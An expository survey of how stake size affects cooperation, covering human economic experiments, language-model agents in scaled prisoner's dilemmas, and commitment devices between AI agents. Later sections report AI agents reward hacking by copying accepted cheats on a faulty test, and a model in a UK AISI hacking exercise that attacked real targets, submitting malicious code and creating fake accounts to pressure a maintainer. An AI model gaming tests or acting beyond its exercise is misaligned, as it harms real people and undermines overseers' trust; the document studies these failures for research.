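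Ultimatum offers may hold up at high stakes because a low offer is risky. Someone who offers 10 per cent of a large sum could lose the other 90 per cent, and people tend to be more cautious when they have more to lose. But the threat of rejection also seems to weaken as stakes grow. In a Slovak experiment, raising the sum from about one hour's wage to 25 hours' wages hardly changed the share offered, but recipients became less likely to reject unfair offers. In north-east India, the share offered and the rejection rate both fell as the sum rose from a fifth of a day's wage to 200 days' wages.

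A recipient who rejects an offer gives up money to punish the person who made it. Rejecting a fifth of $10 costs $2, while rejecting a fifth of $10,000 costs $2,000. Cooperation that depends on victims punishing cheats at their own expense could therefore weaken at high stakes, even if people's sense of fairness stayed the same. A lawsuit with a fixed cost, by contrast, becomes more worthwhile as the disputed sum grows.

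Averages can also hide changes in who is generous. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), participants entered a lottery and decided before the draw what share of the prize they would give to charity if they won. The prize was 5 for 177 of them, 100 for 168 and 1,000 for 171. The largest prize was about a month's salary for people of their age. The average share promised fell as the prize grew, but it was still about 20 per cent when the prize was 1,000. The number who promised half barely changed. However, nobody promised all of the largest prize, whereas giving everything is the most common choice in similar experiments with small sums.

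### One stake or several

Public-goods games test cooperation in groups. In a three-person version, each player might receive 20 units and choose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only two-thirds of each unit he contributes, so he earns most by contributing nothing, but all three earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does. In an experiment by Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, which Larney and colleagues cite, higher stakes did not significantly affect how much players contributed or how much they punished each other.

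Trade often resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, as when a customer pays before the seller ships the goods. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this game in Britain and the United States. The strongest influence on second movers was whether their partner had just cooperated, but they reciprocated less often when doing so cost them more. First movers were about as trusting at high stakes as at low ones, so they didn't seem to expect this drop in reciprocation.

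A similar experiment in Bangladesh found the opposite. Participants could send money to a partner, who could then send some back. As the stakes rose from 40 taka to 1,000, senders sent a smaller share, but their partners were as trustworthy as before. Higher stakes can therefore make people either less trusting or less trustworthy, and it is hard to predict which.

Nearly all these experiments gave each participant only one stake. Researchers in Japan found that stakes had a much larger effect when each person played for several. In their experiment, 479 residents of a Tokyo suburb and the area around it each played nine prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, a player could keep 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50 to $12.50) or give it to a partner, and the researchers doubled any money given. When both players chose at the same time, 85 per cent gave away the 300 yen. Far fewer gave away the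 1,500 yen, and three-quarters of those who kept it had been willing to give away 300.

The participants were probably reacting to how each sum compared with the others rather than to its absolute size. In a second experiment with sums of 100, 200 and 400 yen, cooperation again fell steeply as the sum rose, even though the largest sum was close to the smallest in the first experiment.

The researchers call this behaviour moral bargain hunting. People like to think of themselves as good, and those who can choose when to be good will do it when it costs them little. Cooperation also fell as the stakes rose among players who already knew that their partner had cooperated, so testing partners with small sums before risking larger ones cannot be the whole explanation.

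The Japanese participants also played a separate game in which they could give away any part of 1,000 yen. Of the 151 who gave nothing, 72 per cent cooperated when 300 yen was at stake, but 25 per cent did so for 1,500 yen. The 40 who gave everything cooperated at nearly every stake. Across all participants, generosity in the 1,000-yen game correlated at 0.49 with cooperation at 1,500 yen, but at only 0.29 with cooperation at 300 yen.

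The seller who was honest about one-dollar SIM cards and cheated on $700 phones also faced both small and large stakes, and could be honest only where that meant giving up little money. Experiments in which each person sees only one stake may therefore understate the risk of trusting a seller who has a record of small, honest deals.

### Raising only the temptation

The experiments described so far changed the scale of the game's payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) changed the ratios between them in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. In all eight of their games, two players who both cooperated earned 500 points each. A player who cheated a cooperator earned either 600 or 800, and two players who both cheated earned either 200 or 400 each. The amount a cooperator earned when the other player cheated also varied.

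In one study, 162 students and 160 online workers each played all eight games, without learning the results until the end. In another, 1,609 online workers each played a single game. The table gives the average share of people who cooperated in the four games with each payoff:

| Payoff | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
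| Cheating a cooperator pays 600 | 41% | 54% | 56% |
| Cheating a cooperator pays 800 | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| Two cheats earn 200 each | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| Two cheats earn 400 each | 32% | 46% | 52% |

Raising the defection payoff from 600 to 800 points triples the gain from defecting, from 100 points to 300, so this is relative growth. Cooperation fell by about ten percentage points among people who played all eight games but hardly changed among those who played only one. As in Japan, people responded much more strongly when they could compare games.

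People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Only this result held in every group. The amount a cooperator stood to lose to a defector had no clear effect. People may therefore be more willing to cooperate in large deals if those deals also bring both sides large benefits. But the sums in these experiments were small, and the students earned about £5 on average for half an hour.

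### Prizes worth a year's salary

Television producers can afford stakes that researchers can't. In the American show *Friend or Foe* and the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants secretly choose whether to share a jackpot or take it. If both share, they get half each. If only one takes, he gets everything. If both take, neither gets anything. Unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a contestant whose opponent takes leaves with nothing whether he shares or takes.

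*Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) studied 315 games of *Friend or Foe*, with jackpots ranging from $200 to $16,400 and averaging $2,800. About 45 per cent of the contestants chose to share. They were somewhat more willing to share at $200, but otherwise the size of the jackpot made no clear difference. According to later work on *Golden Balls*, a separate analysis of the same show, *Friend or Foe?*, also found that cooperation barely depended on the stakes.

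These choices give a rough estimate, in dollars, of how much people want to avoid guilt. When the partner shares, taking the jackpot yields half the jackpot more than sharing does. Someone who expects the partner to share and shares anyway must dislike cheating at least that much. The median jackpot among those who shared was $2,700, so Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues infer that avoiding guilt was worth at least $1,350 to half of them.

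However, the pairs built up their jackpots by answering quiz questions, so those who played for the most money had usually spent longer working together. This might have made them more loyal and hidden an effect of the stakes.

The contestants' expectations of each other also mattered. Contestants in the second season could have watched the first, and they seem to have learned to predict which partners would share. The proportion who chose to take the jackpot rose from 49 to 58 per cent, although the average jackpot was smaller. Contestants won 30 per cent of the money they had played for, down from 39 per cent in the first season. Many people cooperate only with someone they expect to cooperate, so news of cheating can reduce cooperation even when the stakes stay the same.

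*Golden Balls* offers a better test because its jackpots depended largely on a random draw. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied 574 finalists who played for an average of £13,416. About a fifth played for more than a typical British worker earned in a year.

When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73 per cent of the finalists chose to share it. The figure fell to about 45 per cent for larger jackpots, but it stayed roughly level above £1,500, even though jackpots went as high as £100,150. In the game with the largest jackpot, one finalist chose to share and the other took everything.

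A fixed sense of guilt can't easily explain why sharing stopped falling. Suppose a finalist thinks her partner has a 45 per cent chance of sharing. Sharing a £1,500 jackpot then costs her about £340 on average, since she gives up £750 if her partner shares and nothing otherwise. For a £50,000 jackpot, the average cost is £11,250. If guilt were worth the same amount of money at every stake, many people who would share the smaller jackpot would try to take the larger one.

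The extra cooperation at low stakes may again come from comparing the jackpot with larger sums. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that several hundred pounds looked like "peanuts" to contestants who had hoped to win tens of thousands, so they felt they might as well share it and look good on television. They estimate that in the earliest episodes, doubling the largest jackpot a pair could have won made a finalist about 12 percentage points more likely to share the jackpot the pair actually got. This effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had seen the show and knew what a normal jackpot was.

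Game shows are still an unusual setting. Producers choose contestants at auditions, partly for their personalities. Contestants know that people will see what they do, and a finalist who expects her partner to take the money can look generous without giving up any money. Finalists can also talk before choosing, and those who clearly promised to share were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. Someone deciding in private whether to take another person's £50,000 would have no audience and might have made no promise.

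### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to The New Daily's *Would you return a lost wallet* (2019), an assistant would walk up to the reception desk of a bank, hotel, museum or police station, say he had found the wallet nearby, ask the employee to deal with it and hurry away. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee would contact the owner.

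Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of the wallets with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries, and the exceptions, Peru and Mexico, were not statistically significant. Cohn and colleagues asked members of the public and professional economists to predict the result, and neither group predicted it correctly.

In Poland, Britain and the United States, the researchers also handed in wallets containing about $94, and employees reported 72 per cent of them. The Economist puts the increase over wallets with less money at about ten percentage points. The difference between 51 and 72 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the larger sum, because the 51 per cent is an average for all 40 countries.

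The researchers think people care about the owner and don't want to see themselves as thieves. Both motives grow stronger when the wallet holds more money. An employee may feel merely lazy for ignoring an empty wallet, but would be stealing by keeping one with $94 in it. Over this range, the moral loss from keeping the wallet grew faster than the financial gain.

The range was narrow, though, and $94 would not change the life of a bank clerk in any of those three countries. The employees were also at work, where they could lose their jobs for keeping a customer's wallet. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference to the results, which suggests that fear of discovery wasn't the main reason for the employees' honesty. But Scientific American notes that the study doesn't show what someone would do after finding a wallet in the street.

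### Cartels in booms

Companies that fix prices together have much more at stake than a receptionist, and guilt towards a rival probably plays little part in their decisions. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in real booms. This is not strong evidence against Rotemberg and Saloner's model, because in the model firms cut prices early enough to stop anyone from cheating, and an outsider would see only a smaller profit margin. But a smaller margin in a boom is also weak evidence for the model, since high demand can attract new competitors who push prices down. Researchers would need to know what each cartel member expected to gain by undercutting the others to tell these explanations apart, and firms have good reason to keep that secret.

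### Does conscience keep pace with the prize?

The economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of fairness predicts selfish behaviour when the stakes are high enough, as Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017) explain in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*. People in his model enjoy repaying kindness with kindness, but this satisfaction has an upper limit. The satisfaction from money has no such limit, so a large enough sum outweighs the wish to repay kindness.

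The wallet and game-show results suggest that guilt does not act as a fixed penalty over the sums that researchers have been able to observe. A likely reason is that guilt depends on the harm to the victim, which usually grows with the prize. Taking £25,000 that another contestant could have had is worse than taking £250. If guilt grew in exact proportion to the money, multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor would not change behaviour. In *Golden Balls*, behaviour did change little as jackpots rose above £1,500.

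This explanation also suggests that conscience would be weakest when thousands of strangers each lose very little, as may happen when someone steals from a blockchain or a large company. The experiments in this section mostly involve one identifiable victim, so they may overstate how much guilt would restrain such a thief.

None of the experiments rules out a limit like Rabin's. A year's salary is a large prize for a contestant, but small compared with a lifetime's earnings and far smaller than the sums that pass through banks and exchanges. In the Indian experiment, where the stakes reached 200 days' wages, people did become less generous. Karagözoğlu and Urhan found no consistent pattern in about two decades of bargaining experiments. They suggest higher stakes make people more cautious, which favours generous offers, but also make fairness more expensive, which favours selfish ones. The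 balance may depend on how rich a participant is, which many experimenters don't record.

Even if average cooperation stayed the same at any stake, it might be too low for many purposes. Suppose ten people each have a key that lets them empty a vault, and only conscience restrains them. If each has a 72 per cent chance of being honest, the share of $94 wallets that employees reported, the chance that all ten are honest is less than 4 per cent. At the 45 per cent found for large jackpots, it is about 0.03 per cent. Conscience can support much ordinary trade, where one dishonest person harms one customer, but it is poor protection for a system that a single defector can ruin.

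### Starting small

Partners who don't know whether to trust each other often begin with a small deal. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) worked out how much larger the next deal should be. In their model, some people always cooperate, some never do, and the rest cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. Nobody knows which kind their partner is.

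Two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each round, a player can either take x points or give the partner 3x. Two cooperators earn 3x each and two defectors earn x each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4x and leaves the partner with nothing. The values of x in the two rounds always add up to 10, but the experimenters can change how the 10 points are divided between them.

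A small first round lets players show good faith at little risk. It also leaves more for the second round, so players have more to gain by winning their partner's trust. Both effects encourage cooperation in the first round, even among people who plan to cheat in the second. As the second round becomes more valuable, more of these people cooperate at first, so early cooperation becomes weaker evidence that a partner can be trusted. The gain from cheating in the second round also grows. The second stake should therefore be larger than the first, but not too much larger.

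Andreoni and Samuelson tested this with 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 of these two-round games, always with a new partner, and most earned between about $7 and $24. The table shows some of the results:

| Value of x in the first and second rounds | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the second round | Average joint earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
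| 9 and 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 4 and 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 3 and 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 2 and 8 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 1 and 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

A pair would earn 20 points by always defecting and 60 by always cooperating. Pairs did best when the second stake was 1.5 to 2 times the first. Even then, they earned less than a third of the possible gain from cooperation.

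When the second stake was nine times the first, 78 per cent of players cooperated in the first round and only 8 per cent in the second, so first-round cooperation was almost useless for predicting what a player would do next. Across all the games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round of 232 games, but they both cooperated again in only 26 of those.

The students also cooperated more whenever little was at stake, which the model doesn't predict. In the second round, for instance, 38 per cent cooperated when x was 1. These students had seen many different stakes, so they may have been looking for chances to act morally while giving up little, like the participants in Japan.

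*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) later let players choose how to divide the stakes. Both players in a pair proposed a division, and a computer picked one at random. Joint earnings again peaked with a split of 4 and 6, and players moved towards that split as they gained experience. They also earned more from it than players who were assigned the same split. It isn't clear why, but a player who sees a sensible split may conclude that somebody in the pair understands how to build trust.

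Real traders also start small, and Andreoni and colleagues cite evidence that this helps businesses form commercial relationships in developing countries. But the experiments suggest that a trader should not jump from a trivial order to a huge one. The phone was worth 700 times as much as a SIM card, so the seller's honest sales of SIM cards were poor evidence that he could be trusted with an order for phones.

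If each deal could safely be twice as large as the last, a buyer would need about ten increases to get from $1 to $700. A two-round experiment can't show that such a long series would work, and Andreoni and Samuelson leave longer games for later research. Gradual increases also do little to secure cooperation in the final deal. Even with the best split, only 16 per cent of the students cooperated in the last round, when there were no later rounds in which to benefit from being trusted.

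## Experiments with AI agents

Testing how people behave with a year's salary at stake is expensive because someone has to pay the money. With language models, researchers can run the same games at any stakes by changing the sum in the instructions. Han and colleagues used this method to test the prediction that multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves behaviour unchanged. They collected 200,000 decisions from five commercial models, and the whole project cost less than $160.

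### One game at ten scales

The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in the form of a criminal interrogation. In each round, two suspects choose between Option A, which amounts to defecting, and Option B, which amounts to cooperating. Their choices bring penalties, and the instructions tell each player to keep its total penalty as low as possible:

| Penalty to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
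|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Player defects | 0 | 6 |

Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and changed nothing else. At the ordinary scale, a player who defects against a cooperator saves 2 points. If the partner then defects in the remaining nine rounds, the player loses 36 points compared with continued cooperation. At the largest scale, the saving is 2,000 points and the loss is 36,000, so defecting is no more tempting than at the ordinary scale. Because the players know when the game will end, backward induction predicts that self-interested players will defect in every round at every scale.

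Each model played against copies of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line of the instructions told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. With ten repetitions of every combination, this made 200 games per model at each scale and 10,000 games in all. The table shows how often each model cooperated at six of the ten scales, along with its lowest and highest rates across all ten:

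| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 27–91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 44–68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 40–49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 37–45% |

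A model's rates would differ a little between scales by chance even if the scale had no effect. To check whether chance could explain the differences, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games thousands of times. For every model, the shuffled games very rarely produced a range as wide as the real one, so all five departed from the prediction.

The largest changes in cooperation came at the smallest payoffs. Grok's cooperation rose from 27 to 82 per cent as the multiplier went from 0.01 to 0.25. Raising payoffs from their ordinary level, a multiplier of 1, to 1,000 times that level had no consistent effect. Cooperation rose by 8 percentage points in GPT and 6 in Grok, fell by 5 in Claude and 9 in Gemini, and hardly changed in Qwen. Grok's cooperation dropped sharply at a multiplier of 100 before recovering, so its rise was not a steady trend.

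These differences partly cancel out when averaged across the five models. The average rate varied by only 15 points across the scales, while a single model's rate typically varied by 25. Stakes have smaller effects on people, and for a given game those effects tend to go in the same direction.

Much of the effect appeared on the first move, when a player had seen only its instructions. Grok's cooperation rate on that move varied by 76 percentage points across the scales. In later rounds, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Claude was 24 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected, but Qwen was 10 points less likely. The threat of losing a partner's future cooperation deters defection only if the partner responds to defection by cooperating less, so it would have done little to deter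 a player facing Qwen.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, found a similar pattern with fewer scales and older models. It multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10 and tested the models in English and Vietnamese. Defection was most common with the smallest penalties, and ordinary and large penalties gave broadly similar results. The effect again varied by model. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large tended to do the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

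### When "selfish" players cooperate more

Telling players to be cooperative or selfish often had the wrong effect. The next table shows how much more often players cooperated when the instructions called them cooperative rather than selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

| Model | Multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1 | Multipliers of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 points | +21 points |
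| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 points | +22 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 points | −30 points |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 points | −68 points |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Claude and Gemini responded in the expected direction at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok never did. Over all ten scales, Qwen cooperated 80 per cent of the time when told it was selfish and 7 per cent when told it was cooperative.

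Han and colleagues think the story may have confused Qwen and Grok, because a suspect can cooperate with either his accomplice or the police. But the story is the same at every scale, so this ambiguity alone can't explain why Claude and Gemini changed direction.

A model that read the penalties as rewards would also reverse the instruction. The same numbers would still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options' roles swapped. Option B would earn a player more whatever the partner did, but both players would earn more if they both chose Option A than if they both chose Option B. A selfish player would therefore choose Option B, which the experiment counts as cooperation. If Claude and Gemini made this mistake mainly when the numbers were fractions, they would behave as the table shows. Huynh and colleagues suspected a related error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to be maximizing its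 penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale.

This explanation is speculative. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded scores matched the rules, but they note that this doesn't show whether the models understood the game. Some of the apparent response to low stakes may therefore come from models misunderstanding small numbers.

### Why the numbers might matter

The effect of scale also depended on the language. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14 per cent at the smallest scale to 100 per cent at the largest, while Gemini's fell from 94 to 60 per cent. In French, Qwen's varied by only 8 percentage points. Cooperation varied most across scales in English for four of the five models.

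The Arabic and Chinese instructions list penalties but tell the players to maximize a reward, so differences between the languages may come from the wording of the instructions. Because that wording is the same at every scale, it doesn't undermine the finding that scale matters within each language.

Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why scale might matter. One is that the story and the line about the player's character stay the same while the numbers grow. This resembles the trader whose conscience is worth a fixed sum that a large enough prize outweighs. But if the fixed text encouraged cooperation, cooperation should fall as the numbers grow, and in GPT and Grok it rose.

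Models may also process fractions differently from whole numbers, since fractional payoffs are rare in their training text. In a small formatting test, adding a decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by about one point. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by about ten, so formatting alone is unlikely to be the cause. Differences in how companies train their models could explain why results vary between models, but the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

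### A population that copies success

In one standard model of how behaviour spreads, multiplying every payoff does make a difference. Han and colleagues applied it to a population of 100 players who follow one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or repeat a move that went well and switch after one that went badly. From time to time, a player compares earnings with another player and may adopt that player's rule. If the other player does better by d points at the ordinary scale and λ is the multiplier, the chance of copying is

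1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × λ × d)).

If the difference is 2 points, the chance of copying is practically 50 per cent at a multiplier of 0.01, 55 per cent at 1 and almost 100 per cent at 100. When payoffs are small, luck largely decides which rules spread, so all four remain common. As payoffs grow, the more profitable rule spreads more reliably, and constant defection profits from every player it can exploit. If players make a mistake in 5 per cent of their moves, the long-run share of constant defectors rises from 27 per cent at the smallest scale to 61 per cent at the ordinary scale and practically 100 per cent at a multiplier of 100. The share was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 versions of the model that Han and colleagues tried.

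The language models moved in the opposite direction. The share of players whose moves most resembled constant defection fell from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok. This doesn't refute the evolutionary model, because that model describes players who change their rules according to what they earn, and the language models were fixed. The evolutionary model's prediction may be more relevant to a market in which owners keep the agents that earn the most and replace the rest.

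### Changing the temptation

Huynh and colleagues also ran a public-goods game, which comes closer to testing relative growth. Three copies of a model each decided whether to put 10 points into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the three players. The multiplier changes how much a player gains by keeping its points while the other two contribute:

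| Multiplier | What each player earns if all contribute | Extra gain for a lone free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2.9 | 19 | 0.3 |

All three models in this game, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, generally cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. This is the direction the honesty condition predicts, because free riding paid best when the multiplier was low. But the multiplier also changes the reward for joint cooperation, which could explain the whole effect. In the experiments of Gächter and colleagues, people also cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. The sample was also small, with six to ten runs per model in each condition.

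In this game, players chose whether to contribute or keep their points, with no police or penalties. Those told to be selfish almost never contributed, so the instruction worked as intended. The 2026 study used different models, but the contrast supports the idea that its interrogation story or penalties caused some of its strange results.

A cleaner test would raise only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and keep the other three payoffs fixed. For example, two cooperators might always earn 3 points each, while the payoff for a lone defector rose from 5 to 50 and then to 500. The interrogation game scaled all payoffs uniformly, so the gain from defecting never grew relative to the loss. A model that cooperated at all ten scales would have shown only that the size of the numbers didn't affect its choice.

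The scaling experiments also lack real consequences, since a model loses nothing from a penalty of 10,000 and nothing in its instructions suggests that anyone else will suffer.

Playing against a copy is unusual as well. Two copies with similar instructions are likely to make similar choices, which makes mutual cooperation easier to reach than it would be between strangers. This setup also excludes cases where a capable agent can exploit or deceive a weaker one. Finally, several of the models were small and inexpensive. A stronger model that reasoned at length before answering might notice that the game was the same at every scale.

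### One cheat leads to others

An agent can also stop following a rule because of what other agents do, even if the stakes stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The rules forbade code written specially to pass the tests and required agents who couldn't finish to stop and explain why.

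When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated as well. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated.

These experiments mostly varied what the agents knew, not the size of the prize. An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that cheating works and that nobody has punished it, so it has reason to expect a smaller loss from cheating. One condition in the first experiment showed the accepted cheat with a higher score, but Vaid did not compare a range of payoffs.

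Fear of punishment can explain only part of the result, though. In one experiment, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheating agent had been penalised. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The record also gave agents working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, and many may simply have used it.

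Telling agents how to succeed also had a large effect. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In teams that saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The statement made clear that passing the tests was enough to win the prize, but it did not offer a larger one.

Behavior differed greatly between models. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The difference may not hold for other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

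Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. No label marked any work as accepted. Vaid also planted honest agents. The share of agents who cheated reached 30 per cent within a few rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings. The cheating did not always persist, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem.

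Warnings were much less effective after the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about a cheat the check had accepted.

Copying could make cooperation collapse rather than weaken gradually as the prize grows, because the first agent to give in may lead others to follow that would have resisted the same prize alone. Vaid's experiments make this plausible, although they didn't test it with a rising prize.

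### A target outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally discovered a more serious failure of restraint. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

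In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's researchers later replayed the exercise in simulations, studying the model's behavior and its answers to questions about what the exercise covered.

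In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

In the lost-wallet experiment, people were more honest when the owner had more to lose. A model with a similar reluctance to harm others should hold back when it can tell that an attack would hurt somebody, but Mythos 5 often attacked anyway. Perhaps it gave harm to a stranger little weight compared with completing the task, or perhaps its reasoning during an attack led it to treat the victim as simulated. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognize the harm, but they are not evidence that it considered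 the harm while planning an attack.

The replays did not vary the value of the prize, so they can't show whether a more valuable one would have led to more attacks. But the model attacked even though the prize was only a piece of test data with no value outside the exercise.

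## What follows for guarantees between AI agents

Someone who lets an AI agent trade for them depends on other people's agents to keep their promises. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* argues that researchers have taken such promises too much for granted:

1. Many schemes for cooperation between AI agents assume that an agent can bind itself. It might disclose its code, rely on an honest mediator or sign a contract that someone will enforce.
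2. Blockchains already offer such commitments to trading programs, and people attack them for millions of dollars.
3. Most real commitments depend on monitoring and penalties, which fall short when a few rare prizes are very large.
4. Cooperation that works in a simulation may therefore fail in use. Researchers should test it with imperfect commitments and real money.

Rare prizes make it hard to set a deposit. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments a month and could gain 50,000 by cheating on one of them and 100 by cheating on any other. A deposit of 1,000 is well above the average gain of about 150, but it leaves the largest payment unprotected. A deposit of 50,000 would protect every payment, but the owner would have to lock up that much all month because of one payment.

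The thefts from Ethereum traders are good evidence that people exploit commitments when the prize is large enough. They don't show how often AI agents would do the same. Sun and colleagues call for experiments to find out. The researchers, who worked for blockchain organisations such as Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, don't want to abandon commitment devices. They think cryptographic commitments can be safer than a single trusted company.

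### Commitment through disclosed code

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program for this game, CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

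If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces a CliqueBot that defects, and can earn at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so game theorists call this pair of programs a program equilibrium.

The temptation T has no effect on this result. If T rose from 5 to 5,000, a player who switched programs would still earn at most 1, because CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that might exploit it. Unlike disclosed code, which prevents a player from earning T, a deposit or a reputation has to grow as T does.

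But CliqueBot is fragile, since a single extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same criticism of early schemes that relied on exact matching. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose text is nothing like its own, and nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

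Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is related to Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The statement "both copies cooperate" meets this condition, because both would cooperate if there were a short enough proof that they do.

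All of this assumes that the program a player discloses is the one that runs. A player who could show DupocBot to his opponent and then run a program that defects would collect T. The swap would gain him 2 points when T is 5, and 4,997 when T is 5,000. The commitment is therefore only as strong as whatever prevents the swap. If an attacker can make the swap by bribing an official or hacking a computer, a large enough gain will make it worthwhile.

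Modern AI agents are also much harder to analyse than DupocBot. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which companies usually keep secret. Another agent may be able to ask them questions, or may have only the name of the company that made them. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs with partial information about each other. In their experiments, programs that had more of this information could sustain more cooperation.

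An agent could instead write a short program to act for it and disclose the program's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models may do better, but even rare errors would matter, because a cheat can look for any programs that readers misjudge.

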